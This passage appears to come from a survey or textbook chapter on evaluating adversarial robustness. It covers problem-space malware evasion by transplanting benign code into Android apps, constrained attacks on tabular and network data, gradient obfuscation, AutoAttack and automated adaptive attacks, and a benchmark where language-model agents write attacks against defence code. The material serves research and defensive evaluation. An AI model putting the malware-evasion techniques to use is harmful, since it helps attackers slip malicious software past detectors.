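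Rotation shows the opposite problem. A digit 1 can be drawn as a white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. If the line is turned by 6 degrees and each pixel moves to the nearest position on the grid, the top five and bottom five pixels shift sideways by one. Ten pixels go black and ten go white, a change of 20 in ℓ0, 4.47 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ change. The picture still shows a 1. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2 and 0.996 in ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the tilted 1 is farther from the original than the 7 is from the 9, and under ℓ∞ the two distances are almost the same.

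### Changing the object instead of its features

A **feature-space attack** changes the numbers that the classifier receives. A **problem-space attack** changes the object itself, such as a program, which the detector's software then converts into numbers. The difference hardly matters for images, because an attacker can usually set each pixel directly, but it matters for programs, because there is generally no way to work back from a list of features to a program that has them.

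Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set four conditions for a problem-space attack:

- The attacker must have the means to make the alterations. Ready-made tools can add sections to a compiled program, but removing some of its imports takes the source code, which someone who rents malware may not have, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out.
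- The object must keep its function, so altered malware must still do its harm.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The alterations must survive any processing that happens before classification. An attacker can disguise an Android app by listing extra permissions, but a check for unused permissions would remove them.

*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware evasion, still uses these conditions, none of which involves a norm. A malware author can add hundreds of harmless features if the program still runs and doesn't look suspicious.

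Pierazzi and colleagues' Android attack transplants working code from harmless apps into malware. To add one feature, it copies the code containing that feature, the functions this code calls and the statements that set up its inputs. It never removes anything from the malware, to avoid breaking it. In tests on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of that detector, taking a few minutes per app on average.

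Transplanted code brings unwanted features with it. Let x be the original features, δ the change the attacker wants and η the changes that come along as side effects. The detector then sees

x + δ + η

The attacker can't easily predict η, which may help or hurt the attack, so a change that works in feature space may fail in a real program. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose on features. The reverse holds if the attacker can also produce every feature change that those constraints permit, which is rarely possible with software. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a piece of malware, in which case no attack algorithm can succeed.

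Checking that a modified program still works is also difficult. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests. In *Tarallo* (2025), original and modified malware ran five times each in an isolated environment and behaved the same in 89 per cent of cases. Some of the remaining differences may have come from malware whose behaviour varies between runs. *DroidBreaker* (2026) warns that many earlier functionality tests were incomplete, so previous work may give the false impression that making functional evasive apps is a solved problem.

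### Learning the rules from data

Researchers often have only the feature table, without the original objects to alter or test. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) therefore learned the rules from the data. They used Valiant's algorithm, which starts with every candidate rule of a certain form and deletes any that a genuine record breaks.

Suppose the data contain four flows: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. The candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS" fails on the last flow, so the algorithm deletes it. Two rules that survive are "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" and "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS". Together they rule out SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, and allow every other combination.

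The number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the study reduced the NSL-KDD network data from 41 features to 11 and the Phishing data from 48 to 10. It also divided continuous features into ranges so that the algorithm could treat them as categories. The algorithm learned 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for Phishing. As a check, the researchers learned rules from the training data alone and applied them to genuine test records. Only 1.7 per cent of the NSL-KDD records and 0.45 per cent of the Phishing records broke any of these rules.

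In these experiments, a rule could contain only one value of each feature. Sheatsley and colleagues chose this limit to give the attacker as much freedom as possible, but it can also discard real constraints. In the example with four flows, no rule of this form remains, so SSH over UDP would count as valid.

Even under these permissive rules, up to 82 per cent of PGD's adversarial examples broke at least one rule. The researchers used a constraint solver to repair the invalid examples, letting it change up to a fifth of the features, or about two per record. This restored 34 per cent of the model's accuracy on Phishing. Some repaired examples no longer fooled the model, and the solver could not repair others.

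That second group makes the 34 per cent hard to interpret. The study counted examples the solver could not repair as correctly classified, and on Phishing the solver failed on about 40 per cent of PGD's examples. A solver that could change more features might have repaired some of them.

A different attack might also have avoided the problem. The same study introduced the Constrained Saliency Projection, which changes one feature at a time using an early form of the Jacobian saliency map described above. After ten steps, at most 10 per cent of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60 per cent for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports that an adapted version of JSMA reached 100 per cent success on most attempted inputs while obeying constraints. Constraints evidently offer much less protection against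 attacks designed to satisfy them than against attacks that ignore them.

### Penalties, projections and repairs

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when an input obeys the rule and grows as the input moves away from it:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if positive, otherwise 0 |
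| a = b | The absolute difference between a and b |
| Both of two rules | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules | The smaller penalty |

One of their datasets, LCLD, contains loan applications. A loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the instalment to 300 and changes nothing else, the penalty is 32.14, before any scaling of the features. The attack can remove the penalty by raising the instalment back to 332.14 or by reducing the loan to about 9,032.

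An attack can enforce validity rules at different points. It can subtract penalties for broken rules from the loss it maximizes, so each step balances fooling the model against obeying the rules. It can project the input back onto valid values after each step. Or it can ignore the rules until the end and then use a solver to find a valid input nearby. C-PGD, a constrained version of PGD, uses penalties for rules whose gradients are easy to follow and repairs violations of the others after each step.

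Projection at every step can trap the search. In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) found that valid inputs sometimes formed small, separate regions, and an attack that had to stay valid throughout couldn't leave the region where it started. Penalties let an attack pass through invalid inputs, but its final input may still be invalid.

Simonetto and colleagues also built MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that doesn't use gradients. It starts with many copies of the original input, which is already valid, then mixes and mutates them. It keeps the candidates that do best on three measures: the model's score, the size of the change and the total penalty. The results below are for neural networks that classify loans and botnet traffic, as percentages of the original inputs:

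| Dataset | Attack | Found a valid input within budget | Fooled the model, ignoring validity | Did both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| | PGD, repaired at the end | 2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | **97.48** |
| CTU-13 (botnets) | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| | PGD, repaired at the end | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | C-PGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
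| | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

Repairing PGD's examples afterwards removed whatever had fooled the model. C-PGD failed on the botnet data, which Simonetto and colleagues attribute to the dataset's 360 constraints, whose gradients can conflict. The botnet results also show how misleading an unconstrained attack can be. An evaluator who counted PGD's invalid examples would report 100 per cent success, and one who rejected them would conclude that the model was safe, even though MoEvA2 could fool it.

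The newer Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines these methods. It first runs CAPGD, a version of C-PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size, and then the slower genetic search. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) instead describes an attack that adjusts the weight on each penalty as it runs, and reports gains in success rate of 2.90 to 47.90 per cent over the strongest competing attack.

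*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* divides attacks into a surface and a traveler. A penalty fits in the loss and a projection fits in the traveler, but a genetic search has no obvious place. None of the 576 attacks built from those parts enforces relations between features, so their rankings on network traffic, phishing pages and malware compare attacks on feature values that may not correspond to real traffic, pages or programs. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, similarly treats the success of unconstrained attacks on intrusion detectors as a weakness of the model, not as proof that an attacker could generate the traffic.

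### How robust tabular models are

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, used CAA to test neural networks on five datasets with known constraints. The attack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and invalid examples counted as failures. This table gives robust accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with adversarial training:

| Network | Botnets (CTU) | Loans (LCLD) | Malware | Phishing URLs | Intensive-care survival (WIDS) |
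|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 / 95.3 | 7.9 / 70.3 | 94.0 / 95.0 | 8.9 / 56.7 | 45.9 / 65.1 |
| RLN | 94.1 / 97.1 | 0.0 / 63.0 | 94.0 / 96.0 | 10.8 / 56.2 | 60.9 / 66.6 |
| VIME | 40.8 / 94.0 | 2.4 / 10.4 | 95.0 / 92.0 | 49.5 / 69.8 | 50.3 / 52.1 |
| STG | 95.3 / 95.1 | 53.6 / 12.1 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 58.0 / 90.0 | 50.3 / 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 99.0 | 11.0 / 91.8 | 5.3 / 58.4 |

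Accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy) is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack (robust accuracy). On the loan data, the five ordinarily trained networks had clean accuracies between 66.4 and 69.5 per cent, but their robust accuracies ranged from 0 to 53.6 per cent. Adversarial training helped in most cases, sometimes greatly, but it made a few models much worse, including STG on the loan data, whose clean accuracy fell to 15.6 per cent.

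The robust figures cover only the class the attacker wants to disguise, such as phishing URLs. A model that labelled every URL as phishing would score 100 per cent, so TabNet's 91.8 is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate. The clean figures also seem to cover only one class. TabNet's clean accuracy on the loan data was 0.0 after adversarial training, probably because it put every application in the other class.

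The high scores on malware call for similar caution. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy call these models completely robust, but the dataset has 24,222 features, many of which record whether a program imports a particular function. If such a feature is stored as 0 or 1, adding one import moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 1, twice the attacker's budget. A malware author has no reason to stay within that limit. On the phishing data, the robust accuracy of TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to zero when the budget rose from 0.5 to 5.

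Among ordinarily trained models, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to attacks that keep inputs valid. A defender who chose a model by testing it only with unconstrained attacks could easily pick one that does badly against attacks that keep inputs valid.

Newer tabular models are still vulnerable. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are foundation models, pre-trained on synthetic tables, that classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples supplied alongside it. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked both with CAA on the loan data. Robust accuracy was 8.5 per cent for TabPFNv2 and 10.2 per cent for TabICL, against 52.6 per cent for STG. Replacing some of the supplied examples with adversarial ones raised a foundation model's robust accuracy from 9.9 to as much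 as 41.2 per cent without changing its weights.

### Measuring what people notice

Images have few validity rules beyond the range of each pixel, so an attacker's main restriction is usually that people shouldn't notice the change. A norm only roughly measures how noticeable a change is. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with the same ℓ∞ budget of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Asked to pick the 20 images that looked most altered, they picked 84 per cent of the images from one attack, 54 per cent from another and about 30 per cent from each of the other two.

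These percentages show which attacks were more visible, but not how often people would notice them in ordinary use. Every image was altered, and choosing 20 out of 40 forces the average to be 50 per cent. In a separate test, people labelled images one at a time as clean or altered, and caught 42 per cent of those from one of the less visible attacks. That test doesn't measure ordinary use either, because people knew to look for alterations.

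One alternative is to limit a **perceptual distance**, which aims to match human judgement. The best-known, LPIPS, passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses instead of the pixels. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that two images look similar below a distance of 0.2 and clearly different above 0.3. The attacker's problem keeps its usual form, with LPIPS in place of the norm:

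find x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y and LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ φ

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes attacks and a form of adversarial training based on a limit on LPIPS distance. It argues that this limit closely approximates the set of all changes that fool a model without being visible to people. But LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attack that optimises against it could find clearly visible changes that it scores as small. Tests with people are still better evidence of whether a change is visible.

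### Rotations, colours and the order of changes

An attacker may also make changes that people notice but find unremarkable, such as tilting a photograph or making its colours warmer. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that rotations and shifts fool leading image classifiers, and that gradient methods don't reliably find the worst ones. An attacker doesn't need gradients, because they only have to choose an angle and two shifts. Trying every combination of 21 angles, seven horizontal shifts and seven vertical shifts takes 1,029 queries.

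*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) combines six kinds of change in one attack: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and a norm-bounded change to the pixels. The attack uses gradient steps to search within a set range for each change. It also has to choose among the 720 possible orders in which to apply them.

The order affects the result because each change acts on the output of the one before it. Suppose an attack multiplies a pixel's brightness by 1.5 and adds 0.1. A pixel at 0.4 becomes 0.70 if the multiplication comes first and 0.75 if the addition comes first. The 0.05 difference is larger than 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget. If the attack adds noise of 8/255 before multiplying, the noise grows to 12/255, so the final image can exceed a norm limit that the original noise satisfied.

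*CARBEN* (2022), an interactive demonstration and leaderboard for these attacks, lets users see how the order of the changes affects a model's prediction. On its leaderboard, a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training falls from a clean accuracy of 62.42 per cent to 3.13 per cent in the hardest test, presumably the one that combines all the changes. A ResNet-50 trained on combined changes falls from 59.96 to 11.65 per cent. These figures may still overstate the models' robustness, because the attack chooses its rotation by gradient steps, a search method that Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable.

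## Searching for the strongest attack on a given defence

A white-box attack follows the model's gradient, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient useless, without making the model any more robust. An attacker can still find adversarial examples in other ways, but an evaluator who runs only PGD will report a high accuracy. Researchers have therefore tried to fit the attack to the defence, first by hand and later by automatic search.

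### Gradients that a defence hides

Suppose a defence rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before the three-feature linear model computes its scores. At x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), classes 1 and 2 score 2.1 and 1.7, and the model correctly picks class 1. Rounding removes any tiny change to a feature, so every derivative is zero and an attack such as BIM leaves the input unchanged.

Without the rounding, the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is 0.08. With it, a change of just over 0.05 is enough, because (0.449, 0.651, 0.551) rounds to (0.4, 0.7, 0.6), where class 2 leads by 2.0 to 1.9. The defence makes the model easier to fool at this input, but the gradient attack still fails.

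Some published defences hide gradients on purpose. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes one called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input alters which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient provides little information about how an attacker should change the input.

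Some defences hide their gradients by accident, as when rounding error wipes out the cross-entropy gradient of a very confident model. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein found that this made PGD almost useless on one CIFAR-10 model.

### Thirteen defences and thirteen failures

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. It credits Athalye and colleagues (2018), who called hidden gradients "obfuscated gradients", with breaking eight.

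By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, whereas almost none had been in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading conferences to see whether these tests were adequate. They reduced the accuracy of all 13 well below what the original papers claimed, in most cases to that of a model without the defence. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported every defence they had picked, and the inventors of all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

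Almost all of the 13 original papers had tested their own adaptive attacks. They often reused attacks that had beaten an earlier defence, with little thought about how to adapt them to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the original ones. Some of the original attacks used a loss that did not track success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to fool the model.

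Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning by someone who has studied the defence.

### AutoAttack: four attacks for every defence

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same year, takes the opposite approach and runs the same four attacks on every model:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, from a single starting point.
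2. APGD with a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks lasts 100 steps. The model counts as robust on an input only if all four attacks fail on it, so AutoAttack, unlike the Pareto Ensemble Attack, uses the best result for each input. The four attacks differ enough that a defence that stops one may still fail against another. For example, hiding the gradient doesn't stop Square Attack.

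Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 per cent for 13 models, which is more telling because the first count includes even small drops. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

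Its running time depends heavily on the model. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reports times between 4 and 818 minutes for CIFAR-10 models on a single graphics processor. Weak models are quick to test because the first attack succeeds on most inputs, which then skip the remaining attacks.

### Adaptive AutoAttack: a new set for each defence

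AutoAttack's weakness is that its inventors chose the four attacks before seeing the defence. Yao and colleagues built a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, that puts together a new set each time. It draws on eight basic attacks with adjustable settings, and lets the search change the loss in most of them. It includes some old and fairly weak attacks, because these occasionally get past a defence that stops stronger ones. With the settings they used for CIFAR-10, the search works like this:

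1. Make altered copies of the model that may have more useful gradients, by removing a layer or replacing its gradient with a smooth approximation. Keep the copy whose adversarial examples best fool the original model.
2. Draw 100 inputs and run 64 candidate attacks on them, using the results so far to choose each new candidate.
3. Run the best 16 on 200 inputs, then the best four of those on 400, and keep the winner.
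4. Run the winner on every input and set aside those it fools. Go back to step 2 with the rest, until there are three attacks.

Steps 2 and 3 take little compute because they quickly discard poor candidates. If a run is one attack on one image, trying all 64 candidates on 10,000 test images would take 640,000 runs. The staged version takes 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 runs, about as many as one attack on the full set.

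Yao and colleagues compared the two programs on 24 defended models, and gave AutoAttack the smooth approximations where it would otherwise have had no gradient to follow. The table shows some of the results, with robust accuracy in per cent. The last column is the total time for the search and for running the attacks it found.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under Adaptive AutoAttack | AutoAttack, minutes | Adaptive AutoAttack, minutes |
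|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained model | 62.80 | 62.79 | 818 | 987 |
| k-winners-take-all | 19.82 | 11.11 | 49 | 211 |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91 | 63.56 | 157 | 279 |
| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image for each attack | 64.91 | **17.70** | 157 | 3,828 |
| Adversarial training with a detector | 77.64 | 39.54 | 101 | 404 |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.64 | **26.87** | 101 | 864 |
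| Adversarial training with random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 | 255 | 1,362 |

On 10 of the 24 models, Adaptive AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack, although one of the ten (k-winners-take-all with adversarial training) reached that margin only because of the longer time limit. The gains came from defences with unusual additions, such as a detector, random changes to the input or a component that hides gradients. On five leading models that rely on adversarial training alone, the two programs' results differed by at most 0.1 points.

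Yao and colleagues describe their attacks as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack on the other 14 models. This is true of the finished attacks, but AutoAttack was faster on all 24 models when the time spent searching for those attacks is included. For an evaluator testing one new defence, Adaptive AutoAttack is more thorough but takes longer. Halving the search time weakened the attacks by at most 0.4 points, so the standard search could be shortened.

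The results also bear on whether adaptive attacks can be automated. For three of the defences, researchers had already built attacks by hand, using techniques that the program's library lacked or that Yao and colleagues removed for the test. On the model with a detector, the search did better, leaving 26.87 per cent accuracy compared with 31.6 for the handmade attack. It did slightly worse on the other two, leaving 2.31 per cent compared with 0.16, and 3.07 compared with 0. In all three cases, the search left much lower accuracy than AutoAttack did.

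That comparison probably makes the search look better than it is. Yao and colleagues assembled their library by studying earlier adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues had broken several of the 24 defences a year before, so the library probably contained the right tools or similar ones. A defence based on a new idea could need a tool the library lacks. Yao and colleagues accept that people still have to invent such tools, and their program automates the trial and error that follows.

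### Composite attacks: each starts where the last one stopped

Every attack in AutoAttack starts from the original input or a random point near it. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead runs attacks in a chain, where each starts from the previous one's output. An attack that fails may still move the input close to the decision boundary, which gives the next one a better start. Between attacks, the program trims the accumulated change to fit the budget, and it keeps any success from an earlier attack.

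For each link, the search chooses an attack, one of eight sizes for its change and one of eight numbers of steps. With six ℓ∞ attacks, an option to do nothing and three links, this gives (8 × 8 × 7)³ settings, or about 90 million. The search uses a genetic algorithm:

1. Create a set of random chains.
2. Score each chain by the accuracy it leaves, with a penalty for the number of gradients it computes.
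3. Make new chains by combining and altering existing ones, favouring those with good scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds and return the best chain.

Mao and colleagues searched for one ℓ∞ attack chain on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, then ran it on seven defended models. It lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.68 points more than AutoAttack did. Searching separately for each model raised the largest gain to 0.87 points. On two ImageNet models, the chain found on CIFAR-10 improved on AutoAttack by about 2 points. These gains are much smaller than Adaptive AutoAttack's largest gains, but most of the models relied on adversarial training, and Adaptive AutoAttack gained almost nothing on models of that kind.

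The chaining itself seems to help. Mao and colleagues compared the chain with running attacks from the same collection separately and counting a success by any of them, using the same number of gradient computations. The chain did better on all seven models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

Mao and colleagues count 800 gradient computations per input for the chain and 4,850 for AutoAttack. The second figure looks high for the version of AutoAttack described above, whose gradient attacks take 1,900 steps in total, so the chain's advantage may be less than sixfold. The search for the chain took three days on one graphics processor. If AutoAttack needs 12 hours to test a robust model and the chain needs two, the time saved exceeds the search time once eight models have been tested. Reusing a chain therefore makes sense for someone testing many similar models, but Mao and colleagues warn that it may not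 carry over to a different kind of defence.

A genetic algorithm was also worth its extra time. The best of 100 random chains, which took eight hours to find, left the first model with 52.09 per cent accuracy. The genetic search reduced accuracy to 49.18 per cent. AutoAttack, which uses a fixed set of attacks, reduced it to 49.25 per cent, so a random search can do worse than a good fixed set.

### Adaptive attacks on security classifiers

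All these results are for images. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) presents a test platform for detectors of malware, spam and hostile network traffic. It includes 15 attacks, eight defences, 12 detectors and five datasets. Many such detectors combine several models, including decision trees, which have no gradient, so six of the attacks don't use gradients. The platform also maps altered features back to values that a real file or connection could have.

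Zhang and colleagues test one attack that combines several methods and adapts to the defence, and another that combines input changes computed on substitute models. They report that using several models together, or training on several attacks at once, doesn't guarantee robustness, and that an adaptive attacker easily beats simple versions of these defences.

They also report that their own defence, which searches for the best weight to give each attack during training, withstands both ordinary and adaptive attacks. This claim deserves more caution than their negative findings. A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that defences often survive their inventors' adaptive attacks and then fail against someone else's.

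### Choosing from a large set of attacks

An evaluator could also search the attacks that Sheatsley and colleagues assembled, 192 of which suit each norm. Trying all 192 on 10,000 test images requires 1,920,000 runs, which would take about 53 hours at a tenth of a second per run.

A faster plan is to try 20 of the attacks on 500 images and run the best five on the full set. The trial takes 10,000 runs and the full tests take 50,000. The total of 60,000 runs is 32 times less work and takes 100 minutes. Keeping five attacks instead of one allows for errors in the trial, because a success rate measured on 500 images can easily be off by 2 or 3 percentage points. It also lets the evaluator keep the best of five results for each image.

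A random choice of 20 would include none of the ten strongest attacks about one time in three. An evaluator can do better by including every loss and optimiser at least once, or by choosing later candidates based on earlier results, as Adaptive AutoAttack does. The 20 should also include attacks that work without gradients. All 192 need gradients, so if the defence hides them well enough, even the full 53 hours could be wasted.

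### Selecting and reporting on the same inputs

Choosing an attack because it did well on certain inputs, and then reporting its success rate on those same inputs, makes the attack look better than it is. Suppose 192 attacks would each fool the model on half of all possible images. On a sample of 500, their success rates would vary around 50 per cent by chance. If they varied independently, the best would score about 56 per cent, then about 50 per cent on new images. The effect is smaller for real attacks, because they tend to succeed on the same images. A larger sample also reduces it. With 10,000 images, the best of the independent attacks would score about 51.4 per cent.

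Mao and colleagues avoided the problem on CIFAR-10 by searching on 4,000 training images and reporting results on the 10,000 test images. Yao and colleagues drew their search samples from the same images they used to report results. Those samples grew to only 400 images in each round of the search, so any bias should be small.

The bias matters much more for claims about the attack, such as that it is the best of 192 or that it will do equally well elsewhere, than for claims about the model. The model gets an adversarial example wrong however many attacks the evaluator tried before finding it, so the evaluator can fairly keep the best of many attacks for each input.

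Randomised defences are an exception. If a defended model mislabels an image 5 per cent of the time by chance, an evaluator who tries 20 times and counts any success has a 64 per cent chance of appearing to fool it on that image. The evaluator should pick the altered image first, then measure how often it fools the model on fresh runs.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search shows only that the attacks tried did not work in the time allowed. For example, the adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all seemed fairly robust under both AutoAttack and the standard adaptive search, but it lost most of its accuracy when Yao and colleagues gave each attack more time per image.

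Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper limit on the real figure, which may be much lower. Agreement between attacks is better evidence when they work in different ways. On the leading adversarially trained models, every attack that the adaptive search chose was a version of APGD, which AutoAttack already contains. The search's close agreement with AutoAttack on those models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Adversarial training has also withstood years of attempts by people using other methods, which makes those models more credible. Only a mathematical proof that covers every allowed change can give a lower limit, and certified defences aim to provide one.

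### Language models that write attacks

Adaptive AutoAttack can combine the techniques in its library, but it can't read a defence's code and write a new attack, as a language model might. Carlini and colleagues, two of whom had said in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, built a benchmark to test whether language models can do this. An **agent**, here a language model that can run code and read the results, receives a defence's code and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. It succeeds if the defended classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its normal accuracy.

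The benchmark has 75 defences. Of these, 24 come from a self-study course, whose makers rewrote published defences to be as short and clear as possible. The other 51 are research code. Carlini and colleagues found them by narrowing some 612,000 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code. They couldn't get most of that code to run within a few hours, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 46 papers.

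General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that divides the job into four stages and checks each one. The table gives the number of research-code defences, out of 51, on which each language model completed each stage:

| Stage | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 | 15 | 12 | 18 | 14 |
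| Obtain a gradient | 22 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Make a full attack work | **11** | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 22 per cent. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Much of the benchmark's difficulty therefore comes from getting old research code to work, which has little to do with how strong the defences are.

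Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 coursework exercises (75 per cent) but only six of the 51 research defences (12 per cent), though one caption in the paper gives nine. The exercises use real defences from the literature, so much of this gap must come from the state of the code. The gap was smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broke 13 of the exercises (54 per cent) and 22 per cent of the research defences. It therefore did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but better on the real code. With so few defences, this reversal could be partly luck, but it is a good reason not to predict performance on real systems from exercises.

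These success rates may overstate the language models' skill, because the models may have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much. The rates may also understate the skill of some models, because the agent's fixed stages may not suit them. The three reasoning models tested, including a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally did worse than the others, and Carlini and colleagues note that such models seem to need a different kind of agent. They also caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original is broken, since some of the benchmark's versions are simplified or use poor settings.

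The results date from March 2025, and coding agents have become much more capable since then. Better programming skills should reduce the failures with outdated libraries and awkward code, so a current agent could probably manage well over 22 per cent. Running an agent cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model, so the inventor of a new defence can easily afford to run one alongside AutoAttack before publishing. If the agent fails to break the defence, that is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failure by AutoAttack, because the agent may not have got the code to run.

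## Comparing defences when no single attack is strongest

A developer choosing between two defences usually compares their accuracy under attack, but the ranking can change with the attack, the norm or the budget. If a stronger attack reverses the ranking under the same norm and budget, the weaker attack missed adversarial examples, and the developer should ignore its results. If a different norm or budget reverses the ranking, both rankings may be correct, because the defences may resist different kinds of perturbation.

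### Crossing curves

The accuracy–budget curves that Sheatsley and colleagues used to rank attacks also work for defences, except that a higher curve is now better. Take two invented models, with accuracy in per cent under a strong ℓ∞ attack:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **95** | **80** | 55 | 25 | 5 |
| Model B | 85 | 75 | **60** | **42** | **28** |

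The curves cross at about 3/255, so testing only at 2/255 would favour A, and testing only at 8/255 would favour B. If the defences are ranked by their average over the curve, the ranking depends on where the curve ends. Up to 4/255, A averages 77.5 per cent and B 73.8. Up to 8/255, A averages 52.5 per cent and B 58.4.

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed curves of this kind as a replacement for figures at a single budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then drew them for published models. Five versions of a small CIFAR-10 network, which differed in their training, kept these accuracies under PGD:

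| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | **62** | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss | 57 | **43** | **27** |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin regularisation for all norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

The robust-loss method trains on a value that the loss provably can't exceed within the budget, and margin regularisation pushes the decision boundary away from the training inputs. Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 but last among the four robust methods at 8/255. At 8/255 it trails the robust-loss method by 19 points and the all-norm method by one point, though the one-point gap could be chance. CIFAR-10 papers commonly use budgets throughout this range. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues checked from three leading conferences reported results at only one budget.

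Testing at a single budget also lets developers train for that budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, changed slope at about 0.1. They suspect that training had moved the boundary just far enough to pass the usual test. Plotting the full curve can reveal this kind of training, although it can't prevent it.

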